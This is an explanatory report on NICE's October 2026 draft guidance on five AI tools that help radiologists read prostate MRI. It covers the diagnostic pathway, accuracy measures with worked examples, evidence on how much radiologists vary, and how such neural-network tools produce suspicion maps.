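# AI tools for reading prostate MRI in the NHS: radiologist accuracy, rising demand and NICE's October 2026 draft guidance

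## What NICE recommended and how prostate MRI is used

On 23 October 2026 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS in England on treatments and technologies, published draft guidance on AI software that helps radiologists read prostate MRI scans. NICE proposed allowing hospitals to use five of these tools for two years while more evidence is collected. Each tool analyses a finished scan, marks areas that could be cancer and scores how suspicious they look. A radiologist then reviews the scan with the software's output and makes the final decision.

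Cancer of the prostate, a gland just below the bladder, is the most commonly diagnosed cancer in England. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect prostate cancer on MRI* (2026), the scope that set the terms of the assessment, reports over 56,000 diagnoses and more than 10,000 deaths a year. National Health Executive's *NICE backs AI prostate cancer detection tools for NHS use* (2026) gives a newer count of more than 58,000 new cases in 2023. Almost everyone diagnosed at the earliest stage lives for at least five years, compared with about 53% of people diagnosed at the latest stage. MRI largely determines who goes on to have a biopsy, so a misread scan can lead to a missed cancer or an unnecessary biopsy.

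NICE assessed seven tools and backed five. It concluded that the other two, hProstate and mdprostate, need more research, according to pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use* (2026).

| Tool | Company | In NHS use in March 2026 | Draft position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR | Siemens Healthineers | Yes | Use for two years |
| DeepHealth Prostate | DeepHealth | No | Use for two years |
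| ProstatID | Bot Image | No | Use for two years |
| Prostate Intelligence (Pi) | Lucida Medical | Yes | Use for two years |
| QP-Prostate | Quibim | Yes | Use for two years |
| hProstate | hevi AI | No | More research |
| mdprostate | mediaire | No | More research |

The proposal would formalise existing NHS use of three of the five tools. DeepHealth Prostate has changed its name more than once. In March NICE listed it as Prostate Suite, previously Quantib Prostate, and older studies call it Quantib. NICE had no information in March on who would use hProstate, for what purpose or how hospitals would install it. That may partly explain why hProstate is not among the five, though NICE did have those details for mdprostate.

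### A conditional recommendation, still in draft

NICE can assess a health technology for early use or for routine use. Early-use assessment is generally for products that have limited evidence and little or no current NHS use, but could meet a high unmet need. Routine-use assessment requires more evidence, and NICE also uses it for products that have completed a period of early use.

For routine use, a committee judges whether a product is clinically effective and worth its cost. For early use, NICE can make a conditional recommendation, which lets the NHS use the product for a fixed time, called the evidence-generation period. NICE then uses the data from that period to reassess the product for routine use. Under *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments*, a chapter of NICE's methods manual, the committee decides whether the NHS should have the technology as an option in the meantime and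 identifies the uncertainties that new data most need to reduce. Older documents call this process "early value assessment", a label that NICE has retired, according to its *Board meeting* paper on changes to the programme.

For prostate MRI, the first question in the scope was whether the tools have "the potential" to be a good use of NHS resources, both clinically and financially. Showing that potential is much weaker than showing that the tools work. NICE chose the early-use route partly because clinical experts had advised that robust prospective evidence, from studies that enrol patients and then follow them, was limited across the kinds of hospital the NHS runs.

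Press accounts differ on whether the draft recommends using the tools during or after the two-year period. Patient Safety Learning's *AI tools could spot prostate cancer more accurately, says NICE* (2026) and National Health Executive both use "during", which must be right because a conditional recommendation is meant to give early access while the evidence accumulates. Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026) has "following", which would keep the tools out of use until late 2028 at the earliest.

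NICE selected the topic on 24 October 2025, started work on 19 January 2026, held a scoping workshop on 16 March and published the scope on 30 March. It commissioned York Health Economics Consortium as the external assessment group, the independent team that reviews the evidence for the committee. NICE had planned to open the draft for comment on 11 August and publish final guidance on 12 November, but the draft came out on 23 October, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*, a page of comment for journalists.

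NICE invited comments on both the draft guidance and the plan for collecting evidence, and the committee can change the wording or the list of tools before the final version. Healthcare Today still described the document as draft guidance on 2 December 2026, so the final version seems not to have appeared yet. If NICE keeps to the intervals in its original schedule, it would publish the final version in late January 2027.

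### From blood test to biopsy

Most people enter the pathway through a GP, who offers a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that the prostate makes. Cancer can raise the PSA level, but so can an infection or the harmless enlargement that comes with age, so a high result is only a reason for further tests. Some GPs also feel the prostate with a finger through the rectum, but this examination is falling out of use, and the British Association of Urological Surgeons and the charity Prostate Cancer UK now discourage it.

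If the PSA level is high, the GP refers the person to hospital. For people who may have cancer that is still confined to the prostate, and who are well enough for treatment that aims to cure it, NICE recommends multiparametric MRI (mpMRI) as the first investigation. An mpMRI scan combines three kinds of image:

- T2-weighted images, which show the anatomy of the gland.
- Diffusion-weighted images, which show how freely water moves through the tissue. Tumours pack cells tightly, and water moves less freely in them.
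- Dynamic contrast-enhanced images, a rapid series that follows an injected contrast agent as it flows through the blood vessels.

Some centres use a shorter scan, called biparametric MRI (bpMRI), that leaves out the injection and the third kind of image. The injection needs a cannula in a vein and a longer appointment. An expert who commented for the Science Media Centre on a trial comparing the two scans said the extra time means fewer scans in a day. The expert also said a clinician has to be on hand because the contrast agent can cause allergic reactions in a few patients.

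In most cases a single radiologist reads the images and writes the report, and no colleague routinely checks the reading. NICE is referring to this missing check when it talks about a second pair of eyes.

The radiologist scores the suspicion of cancer from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), using one of two scales. The Prostate Imaging Reporting and Data System (PI-RADS) ties each score to specific appearances on each kind of image. The diffusion images count most in the outer zone of the gland, where most cancers start, and the T2-weighted images count most in the inner zone around the urethra. The contrast images mainly serve to raise some borderline findings in the outer zone from 3 to 4, which helps to explain why some centres leave them out. The Likert scale has no such fixed criteria, so the radiologist gives an overall judgement and can take the PSA level and medical history into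 account.

Under the guidance that NICE describes, the hospital should offer a biopsy to anyone who scores 3 or more. People who score 1 or 2 may choose one after a discussion of the risks and benefits. If an AI tool leads a radiologist to change a 2 to a 3, the patient should therefore be offered a biopsy, while a change from 3 to 2 may spare them one. A change from 4 to 5 has much less effect on what happens next. Radiologists are also least sure about scores of 3. For people with a PI-RADS score of 3, the European Association of Urology suggests using PSA density, the PSA level divided by the size of the prostate, to help decide whether a biopsy is worthwhile.

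A urologist or specialist nurse takes the biopsy with a needle, either through the wall of the rectum or through the skin behind the scrotum. According to NICE's scope for a separate assessment of AI for biopsy slides, in the second method the operator samples six to eight sites under local anaesthetic and takes up to four cores of tissue from an area that looks suspicious on the MRI. The radiologist's report therefore has to locate the suspicious area correctly as well as score it. Some hospitals use software to match the MRI to the live image during the biopsy, while in others the operator matches them by judgement. NICE's *MRI fusion biopsy systems for diagnosing prostate cancer* (2025) found that the software was promising but that estimates of its cost-effectiveness were very uncertain.

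A pathologist examines the cores under a microscope and grades any cancer by how abnormal its growth pattern looks. The traditional Gleason score adds the grades of two patterns in the tissue. Pathologists now also sort the results into five grade groups. Grade group 1 cancer (Gleason 3+3) usually grows so slowly that it may never cause harm. Grade group 2 cancer (Gleason 3+4) contains some of a more aggressive pattern, and cancers in groups 3 to 5 contain more of that pattern or an even more aggressive one.

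"Clinically significant prostate cancer" usually means grade group 2 or above, which is likely enough to cause harm that doctors want to find it. The scope does not define a threshold, and studies do not all use the same one. The distinction matters when judging AI tools because a tool that helped radiologists find many more grade group 1 cancers would increase diagnoses but could easily leave patients worse off, with biopsies, anxiety and treatment for a disease that would never have caused them problems.

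Doctors use the cancer's grade, the PSA level and the extent of the cancer on imaging to assign a person to a risk category, which guides the choice between active surveillance (regular monitoring without immediate treatment), surgery and radiotherapy. If the biopsy is negative but the MRI score was 3 or more, a team of specialists should discuss whether significant cancer is still possible and whether to repeat the biopsy.

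Reading the scan is one of several steps in NHS England's best-practice timetable. As NICE sets it out, the timetable allows nine days from GP referral for the MRI and any biopsy, then five for the pathology, or 14 in total. One-visit clinics have seven days for the scan and biopsy, and NHS England's *NHS artificial intelligence (AI) trial to diagnose prostate cancer* (2025) gives seven days as best practice in general. The 28-day standard (formally the Faster Diagnosis Standard) is a looser target for telling people with an urgent referral whether they have cancer.

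### Who the recommendation covers

An early-use recommendation applies only to the uses in its scope. Here, the scope covers people with suspected cancer that appears confined to the prostate, who are having MRI as their first investigation and have never had a prostate biopsy. The scan may be mpMRI or bpMRI, and may take place at a specialist centre, a district general hospital or a community diagnostic centre.

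NICE left out screening (scans of people with no symptoms or other sign of disease), active surveillance, and the search for returning cancer after treatment. Cancer is rarer in a screening population than among people referred by GPs, so a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity would produce more false alarms for each cancer it found. Surveillance is a different task because the radiologist already knows about the cancer and wants to see whether it has changed. Makers can intend their products for more people than NICE's draft covers. In March, the intended uses of DeepHealth Prostate and ProstatID included adults with a family history of prostate cancer, whether or not anyone suspected the disease, whereas the draft would not cover a person with a family history alone.

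In its review protocol, which NICE published, the external assessment group planned to examine AI used alongside a qualified radiologist. The alternative in the scope is a qualified radiologist working without AI. This comparison would not support letting software report scans alone.

### The two claims

Adrian Hayter, a GP and NICE's chief medical officer, said in a statement carried by Healthcare Today that the tools could make radiologists more accurate and more consistent at finding clinically significant cancer, and could also help the NHS cope with the rising number of scans. Pharmaphorum quoted Anastasia Chalkidou, who directs NICE's HealthTech programme, as saying that the tools have the "potential to act like a second pair of eyes" and "could help identify people whose scans need priority review".

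The first claim covers both accuracy and consistency. Greater accuracy would mean that radiologists miss fewer significant cancers, send fewer people without one for biopsy, or ideally both. A tool can easily improve one of these while worsening the other, by making radiologists more or less ready to give a score of 3. Greater consistency would mean that the same scan gets the same score whoever reads it. This is valuable where skill varies, but it does not guarantee accuracy, because radiologists who all follow the same software will also share its mistakes.

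The claim about demand is less precise, and NICE described several ways it might come true. The software could shorten each reading by automating tasks such as outlining the prostate to measure its size. It could also sort the queue (triage) so that a radiologist sees the most suspicious scans first. Clearer reports could avoid later meetings to work out what the radiologist meant. Shortening each reading most directly frees radiologists' time. Triage gets some people to a biopsy sooner, but it moves others further back and leaves just as many scans to read.

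Hayter also said that the tools would "support, not replace, radiologists", who would still review both the scan and the AI results. This review safeguards accuracy but limits how much the tools can reduce the workload. They save time only when they shorten the reading of a scan by more than the time needed to check the AI results.

Like both officials, the committee was careful to speak of what the tools could do. It concluded that they have the potential to improve accuracy and consistency, particularly in places without specialist expertise, but that it needs more evidence on how they perform in routine NHS practice, as Patient Safety Learning reported. NICE states the problem as fact: MRI is effective at detecting prostate cancer, but the quality of the reading varies with the radiologist's expertise, and demand for scans has grown. It based the scope's descriptions of the tools on public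 material and information from manufacturers and experts, and noted that it had not independently evaluated those descriptions. Over the two years, the manufacturers will have to show how accurate the tools are in real hospitals and how they affect biopsy numbers, waiting times, radiologists' workload and patients' health, which covers both of Hayter's claims.

Amy Rylance of Prostate Cancer UK told Healthcare Today that the decision means men "can get a faster and more accurate diagnosis", which is more than the committee concluded. Prabhakar Rajan, a professor of urology at Queen Mary University of London, was closer to the draft. Rajan told the Science Media Centre that the evidence was limited, and distinguished promising performance at spotting or ruling out abnormalities from proof that patients do better. A tool could detect abnormalities well without improving patients' outcomes,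 for instance if most of the additional cancers it found would never have caused harm.

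## How accurately radiologists read prostate MRI without AI

NICE's case for the tools depends on the premise that radiologists vary in how accurately they read prostate MRI, especially when the findings are borderline. Its scope does not quantify this variation, which is hard to measure because a study's results depend on who reads the scans, which men then have a biopsy and how thoroughly the biopsy samples the prostate.

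### Measures of accuracy

Researchers usually call a scan suspicious if it scores 3 or more. They then compare each reading with a later result, usually a biopsy, which serves as the reference standard. Every man falls into one of four groups:

- True positive (TP): a suspicious scan and significant cancer.
- False positive (FP): a suspicious scan but no significant cancer.
- False negative (FN): a clear scan but significant cancer.
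- True negative (TN): a clear scan and no significant cancer.

Men with only grade group 1 cancer normally count as having no significant cancer. Four measures follow from these counts:

- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of men with significant cancer whose scans the reader calls suspicious.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of men without significant cancer whose scans the reader calls clear.
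- Positive predictive value (PPV) = TP / (TP + FP), the share of men with suspicious scans who have significant cancer.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) = TN / (TN + FN), the share of men with clear scans who do not have it.

All four depend on the cut-off. The AUC (area under the curve) does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen scan with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it, with ties counting as half:

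AUC = P(cancer scan scores higher) + ½ × P(the two scans tie)

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Two radiologists can have the same AUC and still send very different numbers of men for biopsy if one gives a score of 3 more readily.

Studies can measure accuracy per patient or per lesion (an individual suspicious area). If a radiologist marks a harmless patch on the left of the prostate and overlooks a cancer on the right, the result is a true positive per patient, because the man has cancer and his scan got a suspicious score. The same reading counts as one false positive and one false negative per lesion.

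Consistency needs a measure of its own, because two radiologists who both give a 2 to a man with cancer agree perfectly and are both wrong. Researchers often use a statistic called kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Prostate MRI learning curves*, a study of trainees, expert reviewers agreed on whether the score was 3 or more, the usual threshold for offering a biopsy, in 81% of 200 cases and disagreed in the other 38. Chance alone would give about 49% agreement, so kappa was (0.81 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.63, which is conventionally called "substantial" agreement.

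### An example with 1,000 men

The table shows what would happen if two readers each read scans from the same 1,000 men, 400 of whom had significant cancer, and every man with a suspicious scan had a biopsy. Reader A has 88% sensitivity and 50% specificity, while reader B has 90% and 60%. The table also shows the results if only 200 of the men had significant cancer.

| Men with significant cancer | Reader | Cancers found | Cancers missed | Men without it sent for biopsy | PPV | NPV |
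| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | A | 352 | 48 | 300 | 54% | 86% |
| 400 | B | 360 | 40 | 240 | 60% | 90% |
| 200 | A | 176 | 24 | 400 | 31% | 94% |
| 200 | B | 180 | 20 | 320 | 36% | 96% |

With 400 cancers, reader B finds eight more than reader A and spares 60 men an unnecessary biopsy. Most of the benefit comes from reader B's higher specificity.

When cancer is half as common, reader A's PPV drops from 54% to 31%, even though the reader interprets scans just as well. A difference in PPV between two hospitals may therefore reflect how common cancer is among their patients rather than how well their radiologists read scans.

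### Flaws in the reference standard

In ordinary practice, many men with a score of 1 or 2 never have a biopsy, so nobody knows for certain whether they have cancer. Researchers can leave these men out or count them as free of cancer, but both choices distort the results. In the earlier example with 400 cancers, reader A calls 348 scans clear, and 48 of those men have cancer. Suppose a random quarter of the 348 have a biopsy.

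| Measure | True value | Study leaves out men without a biopsy | Study counts them as cancer-free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 88% | 97% | 97% |
| Specificity | 50% | 20% | 53% |
| PPV | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| NPV | 86% | 86% | 97% |
| AUC | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

(For a reading with only two possible results, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity.)

Leaving out the men who had no biopsy removes 36 of the 48 missed cancers, which inflates sensitivity. It also removes three quarters of the correct all-clears, so specificity falls sharply. Counting these men as cancer-free instead records the 36 missed cancers as correct all-clears. The PPV stays the same either way because it depends only on men with suspicious scans, all of whom had a biopsy. In practice, doctors don't choose which men with clear scans to biopsy at random. They tend to choose the men who worry them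 most, for example because of a high PSA level, so the NPV among biopsied men is lower than the NPV among all men with clear scans.

In *An Assessment of PI-RADS v2.1* (2026), three experienced radiologists scored scans from 102 men who had all gone on to biopsy. Their averaged scores had 100% sensitivity for significant cancer but only 36% specificity. The radiologists may have been that cautious, but a study of only biopsied men would tend to show high sensitivity and low specificity anyway.

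Biopsies also miss tumours. If they missed a tenth of the cancers in reader A's suspicious scans, 35 correct readings would be counted as false alarms and the measured PPV would fall from 54% to 49%. Specificity and AUC would also look too low. When a scan looks clear, the operator has no target for the biopsy. If the biopsy then misses a cancer, the reader's mistake is counted as a correct all-clear, which makes sensitivity and the NPV look too high.

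### The PROMIS trial

The PROMIS trial avoided most of these problems by giving every man a far more thorough biopsy than usual, whatever his scan showed. *Multiparametric MRI to improve detection of prostate cancer* (Brown, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) reports the full results. The trial recruited men at 11 NHS hospitals in England between 2012 and 2015, and 576 completed all three tests: an mpMRI scan, a template mapping biopsy that sampled the prostate every 5 mm, and the ultrasound-guided biopsy through the rectum that was standard at the time. Radiologists reported the scans before the biopsies. The surgeons did not know the MRI results, and different pathologists examined the two sets of samples.

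The template biopsy found significant cancer in 230 men, or 40%, the same proportion as in the first half of the example. The radiologists had called the scans of 213 of these men suspicious, a sensitivity of 93% (95% confidence interval 88% to 96%). They had called 141 of the other 346 scans clear, a specificity of 41% (36% to 46%). The PPV was 51% and the NPV 89%. None of the 17 missed cancers had a Gleason score of 4+3 or above, the scores at which the more aggressive pattern predominates.

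The standard biopsy found only 48% of the significant cancers. Its operators worked without the MRI, so a modern biopsy that targets an area marked on the scan should do better. If the MRI readings had been judged against the standard biopsy alone, many correct ones would have looked like false alarms.

Brown and colleagues also published how many men with and without cancer received each score. Those counts give an AUC of about 0.82. Raising the cut-off from 3 to 4 would have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity, both to 78%.

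PROMIS probably shows what NHS radiologists can achieve under good conditions, and average performance may well be lower. The readers were dedicated urological radiologists with central training. An outside company checked the images, and hospitals repeated any scans that weren't good enough. The trial excluded men with a PSA level above 15 or a very large prostate.

The trial also used an unusual main definition of significant cancer, which was a Gleason score of at least 4+3 or at least 6 mm of cancer of any grade in a single core. If it had counted every cancer with a Gleason score of 7 or more, which is close to the usual definition today, 53% of the men would have had significant disease. The 93% sensitivity therefore can't be compared directly with results from studies that use grade group 2 as their threshold.

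### Variation between centres

Recent results from routine practice are similar on average. Bao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance benchmarks of MRI for prostate cancer*, collected reports on 20,429 men from nine Chinese hospitals and found a pooled sensitivity of 92.6% and specificity of 51.5%. They compared these with a meta-analysis of 70 studies worldwide, which found a sensitivity of 96% and specificity of 43%.

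Accuracy varied widely between centres. Bao and colleagues treated three district hospitals as one centre and had to rescore one hospital's scans because the images predated PI-RADS. Across the remaining centres, sensitivity ranged from 86% to 96% and specificity from 36% to 58%. Among the 600 men without significant cancer in the example, that range of specificity would mean 250 to 385 unnecessary biopsies.

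Some of this variation comes from how readily radiologists give high scores. In one multicentre study described in the review *Targeted biopsy with or without systematic biopsy in PI-RADS-stratified prostate biopsy*, some centres were twice as likely as others to give a score of 4 or 5. The share of men with significant cancer ranged from 23% to 68% among those with a score of 4, and from 49% to 87% among those with a score of 5. A urologist therefore needs to know which centre gave a score of 4 to judge how likely significant cancer is.

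In the Chinese results, the district hospitals had the highest AUC (0.895) and a specialist cancer hospital had the lowest (0.777), so accuracy did not simply rise with expertise. However, 58% of the cancer hospital's patients had significant cancer, against 34% at the district hospitals, and its patients without significant cancer may have had scans that were harder to tell apart from cancer. A senior radiologist with over ten years' experience also reviewed each report, which most NHS scans do not get, and this could have reduced the effect of any gap in skill.

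### How much comes from the reader

Researchers can isolate the reader's effect by having different people read the same scans, which keeps the images and patients constant. *A Comparison of Magnetic Resonance Imaging Assessment and Biopsy Outcomes* (2025) did this in two Swedish regional programmes that offer organised prostate cancer testing, where radiologists centrally reviewed scans that had already been read locally. In an analysis that excluded the reviewers' own hospitals, the positive predictive value for cancer of grade group 2 or above was 57% at the first reading and 83% after the review.

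Before the review, local radiologists had given 18% of 50-year-old men in Skåne a score of 4, but only 5% of those in Västra Götaland. The reviewers gave that score to about 8% in both regions, so the excess of 4s in Skåne came almost entirely from how its radiologists read the scans. In Skåne's largest centre, 17 of the 26 men with a score of 4 had benign biopsies.

This is the best evidence for NICE's premise, but it has two limitations. A stricter reader usually achieves a higher PPV but may miss more cancers, which PPV does not measure. The programmes also tested men in the general population rather than men referred by GPs.

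In the Michigan study *Urologist and radiologist contributions to variation in prostate cancer detection*, Triner, Ginsburg and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the variation in finding significant cancer came from radiologists and how much from urologists. They analysed biopsies of 2,045 suspicious areas in 1,544 men, using data that covered 115 radiologists and 86 urologists.

| PI-RADS score | Areas with significant cancer | Variation due to radiologist | Variation due to urologist |
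| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 16% | 7% | 15% |
| 4 | 36% | 7% | 5% |
| 5 | 64% | 17% | 1% |

A 17% share has large consequences. If a radiologist one standard deviation above the average gave a score of 5, the model predicted an 83% chance that the biopsy would find significant cancer, compared with 48% for a radiologist one standard deviation below. Some radiologists seem to give 5s to areas that others would score lower.

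About 80% of the variation remained unexplained after the researchers added the patient's age, PSA level, prostate size, family history and rectal examination. Some of that must be chance, because two areas that look alike on a scan can differ under the microscope. Raw detection rates ranged from 0% to 100% for some scores, but half the radiologists had seven or fewer scans in the data, so the extremes mean little. The study also included only men who had a biopsy of a suspicious area, so it measured false alarms much better than missed cancers.

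Image quality could account for some of the remaining variation between radiologists. A radiologist usually reads scans from the same few machines, so a poor scanner can make a good radiologist seem less accurate. Bao and colleagues did not measure image quality, which is hard to measure. In *Real-world Inter-rater Agreement of PI-QUAL Version 2*, four radiologists graded scans on a standard quality scale and agreed barely more often than by chance (κ = 0.03). Until radiologists can agree on which scans are poor, researchers will struggle to estimate how much better images would reduce the variation.

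These studies show that readers differ, but not that specialists are better. The review of targeted biopsy cites more direct evidence on practice. Radiologists who read few prostate scans a year, or had no specialised training, missed more cancers, and reading more than 50 a year lowered that risk.

In the trainee study, experience with prostate scans also seemed to matter more than general experience in radiology. The ten radiology trainees and four urology trainees improved fastest over their first 50 cases, and the radiology trainees' earlier years of training made no clear difference to how often they matched the experts' scores. However, the study measured how well trainees learned to agree with the experts' consensus, which can itself be wrong.

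NICE is therefore right that accuracy varies with the reader, and practice is a plausible reason. The size of the gap between specialist and general radiologists in the NHS is much less certain. The Swedish result suggests the gap could be large where local readers give too many high scores. PROMIS did not measure the gap because all its readers were specialists.

### Borderline scans

A score of 3 means the radiologist cannot tell whether significant cancer is likely. It is the lowest score at which a hospital should offer a biopsy.

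| Score | Significant cancer in PROMIS | In nine Chinese hospitals | In the worldwide meta-analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| 2 | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| 3 | 21% | 25% | 18% |
| 4 | 58% | 58% | 52% |
| 5 | 81% | 86% | 81% |

The columns use somewhat different definitions and scoring systems, but the risk rises steeply between scores of 3 and 4 in all of them. The risk at a score of 3 is much closer to the risk at 2 than to the risk at 4.

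In PROMIS, 163 men had an MRI score of 3, and 34 of them had significant cancer. The other 129 made up 63% of the trial's false positives. Offering a biopsy to every man with a 3 would mean offering one to nearly four men without significant cancer for each man with it. Offering none of them a biopsy would have tripled the number of significant cancers missed, from 17 to 51.

Radiologists also disagree about which scans belong in this category. In *Ultra-fast biparametric MRI in prostate cancer assessment*, two readers scored the same 123 mpMRI scans and had good overall agreement (κ = 0.83), but one gave a score of 3 to five men and the other to 27. If every man with a score of 3 or more were sent for biopsy, the first reader would have sent 57 men and the second 77. The readers gave almost the same number of 4s and 5s, so nearly all of that difference came from borderline scans.

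NICE suggests that some clinicians may overstate the risk when they are uncertain, so that a biopsy goes ahead. This would be a deliberate choice about how much risk to accept. Two radiologists could see the same things on a scan and still report different levels of risk, so better detection would not necessarily change that choice.

PSA density can help with borderline scans, but perhaps not much. *An Assessment of PI-RADS v2.1* found that men with suspicious scans were more likely to have cancer if their PSA density was 0.15 or more. By contrast, *Analysis of Operator Expertise in MRI/TRUS Fusion-Guided Prostate Biopsy* found significant cancer in 15% of men with a borderline score of 3, and the rate was similar below and above a PSA density of 0.11 (17% and 15%). The different cut-offs may explain the conflict, and both studies had few borderline cases.

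### Describing where a lesion lies

NICE notes that hospitals have no standard way of reporting prostate MRI. Reports differ in how they describe a lesion's location and how much detail they give. If a report is unclear, the clinician may biopsy the wrong area and miss a cancer that the radiologist scored correctly.

Radiologists can disagree even about which part of the prostate they are looking at. They divide it from top to bottom into the base (next to the bladder), the mid-gland and the apex. In the P-SMART study (*Prostate: simplified MRI anatomy recognition and training*), 43 readers from 16 countries, including 15 experts, assigned each of 156 marked spots to one of these parts. Agreement was only fair (κ = 0.40) with the PI-RADS method of dividing the gland, and rose to 0.57 with a simpler method. The researchers had excluded two readers who consistently confused the apex and the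 base, so agreement in everyday practice could be lower.

The wording matters most at hospitals that don't have software to match the MRI to the live ultrasound. This software can copy an outline of the lesion onto the ultrasound, but someone still has to draw the outline correctly, align the images and place the needle.

Those steps may explain why the urologist accounted for more variation than the radiologist at a score of 3 in the Michigan study. The model predicted that a urologist one standard deviation above average would have a 23% chance of finding significant cancer in an area with that score, compared with 6% for a urologist one standard deviation below. *Analysis of Operator Expertise* found almost no difference between less and more experienced operators at the same score (13% and 16%). Both results could be true if operators differ in skill for reasons other than experience.

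A missed target also distorts measured accuracy, because the benign result makes a correct reading look like a false alarm. Per-patient results can hide the opposite error, in which the radiologist marks the wrong area but a routine sample from elsewhere happens to find the cancer. NICE's external assessment group planned to gather results both per patient and per lesion, and to look at the effects of radiologists' experience and image quality. PROMIS reported its main results per patient, but its radiologists also scored 12 regions of each prostate so that later analyses could test whether the suspicious region and the cancer were in the same place. Those analyses would compare three rules for a match: the same region, the same or a neighbouring region, and the same side of the gland. A reading could count as correct under the loosest rule and wrong under the strictest, so per-lesion figures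 are comparable only between studies that use the same rule.

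## How the five tools analyse a scan and fit into the radiologist's work

According to NICE, every tool it assessed can outline the prostate, mark suspicious regions, classify the risk and produce a summary report. The tools can influence where the radiologist looks, what score the scan gets and how the report describes a lesion's position. They analyse a scan only after it is finished, so they cannot improve a blurred image.

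### One scan, step by step

In an invented case, a 64-year-old man with a PSA level of 6 ng/ml has an mpMRI or bpMRI. The scanner produces several stacks of images, one for each type of image, and saves them as DICOM files. This standard format for medical images also holds details such as the patient's identity and the spacing between slices. The files go to the hospital's picture archiving and communications system (PACS), where radiologists open scans. The AI software receives a copy, either on a computer in the hospital or over the internet.

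The software first has to find the right images and check that they are usable. Finding them can be difficult because hospitals label the same kind of image differently. A missing set of images, a patient who moved or a metal hip can also spoil the analysis. The external assessment group therefore planned to collect figures on technical failures and on people excluded from studies, according to NICE's published protocol.

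Next, the software outlines the prostate and calculates its volume by counting voxels, the small blocks that make up the image. If each voxel measures 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 mm, a 50 ml prostate contains about 66,700 of them. Radiologists working by hand usually measure the gland's length, width and height, multiply the three together, and then multiply the result by 0.52, as if the prostate were a regular oval.

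With a volume of 50 ml, the man's PSA density is 6 / 50 = 0.12. If the software left out a fifth of the gland, the measured volume would fall to 40 ml and the density would rise to 0.15, the cut-off for higher risk in *An Assessment of PI-RADS v2.1*. The radiologist therefore needs to check the outline of the gland as well as the suspicious areas.

The software then scores how suspicious the tissue looks. It can show the result as a heat map, which is a coloured layer over the scan, or as a single score for the whole patient. Health Innovation East Midlands, an NHS-linked body that promotes new technology, says Prostate Intelligence (Pi) sorts patients by their likelihood of significant cancer and produces both images and calculations. Experts told NICE that heat maps and risk scores may help users understand software that otherwise gives no reason for its conclusions. However, a heat map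 shows only which areas were scored as suspicious, and the radiologist still has to work out why.

A summary report combines the measurements and the marked areas. Every report from the same software has the same layout, which could help with the inconsistent descriptions of location that NICE complained about. But even a clear diagram would misdirect the needle if it marked the wrong area.

Finally, the radiologist examines the original images along with the AI output and decides which marks to accept. The radiologist then gives a PI-RADS or Likert score and signs the report, which the urologist acts on.

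### How a neural network produces a map of suspicion

Software of this kind usually relies on a neural network, a long series of simple calculations with adjustable numbers called weights. Each voxel enters the network as a set of brightness values, one from each kind of image. The first layers multiply the values of neighbouring voxels by weights and add up the results, which picks out simple features such as edges. Later layers combine those features into larger patterns, such as a dark patch with a smudged border. Each voxel ends up with a total, z, which a formula converts to a suspicion score, p, between 0 and 1:

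p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Nobody programs the network with a description of cancer. Developers collect scans from past patients whose biopsy results they know, and mark where the biopsies found significant cancer. The weights start out random, so the first maps are meaningless. A training program compares each map with the marked scan and gives every voxel a penalty:

- −ln(p) if the voxel lies in a cancer
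- −ln(1 − p) if it does not

A score of 0.2 for a cancerous voxel has a penalty of 1.61, while a score of 0.8 has a penalty of 0.22. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the total penalty, then repeats this many thousands of times. Developers should then test the network on scans that were not used in training.

Makers vary this method. The NHS Innovation Accelerator's product profile, *Prostate Intelligence (Pi)*, describes a combination of conventional image processing and deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers.

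Errors in the training examples limit the network's accuracy. If a biopsy needle missed a tumour, the developers may have marked cancerous tissue as harmless, and the training program will have penalised the network for correctly identifying it as cancer. NICE warns that performance may differ in groups with too few people in the training data. It names people from Black African or Caribbean backgrounds, those with a family history, people aged 40 or below and people with unusual anatomy or a very enlarged prostate.

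The software needs a threshold to turn a map into a flag. Suppose ten men have scans, and each man's score is the highest value on his map. The four men with significant cancer score 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.35. The six without it score 0.65, 0.45, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10.

| Software flags scores of | Men with cancer flagged | Men without cancer flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 or more | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
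| 0.5 or more | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.3 or more | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 |

The AUC is 0.875 in every row, because the man with cancer has the higher score in 21 of the 24 possible pairs. Two hospitals could use the same network with different thresholds and get very different numbers of flags. A score of 0.6 also doesn't necessarily mean a 60% chance of cancer. Developers often train networks on sets of scans with a higher proportion of cancers than a hospital would normally see, which can push the scores up.

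All the tools that NICE assessed use fixed algorithms in clinical practice, so they do not learn from new patients' scans. If a radiologist keeps rejecting the same false alarm, the software will continue to raise it until the maker issues an update. Fixed algorithms do help consistency, since the same images should always produce the same result, including any mistakes.

### When the radiologist sees the result

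A hospital can show the AI result during the first reading, hold it back until the radiologist has scored the scan, or use it only to decide which scans to read first.

The software has the most influence when the radiologist sees its results during the first reading. Its marks can draw attention to a tumour the radiologist would have overlooked, and having the outline and volume from the start could save time. However, nobody then knows what the radiologist would have concluded alone, and the marks may lead some radiologists to rely too much on the software.

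If the AI is a second reader, the radiologist settles on a score before opening the AI result, then decides whether to change it. This keeps the first opinion independent and lets the hospital check later whether the changes were improvements. It is unlikely to save much time, because the radiologist has already done a full reading. The Royal College of Radiologists' entry *Prostate Intelligence™ (PI™)*, last updated in February 2024, describes the tool as a diagnostic aid that provides "a secondary read".

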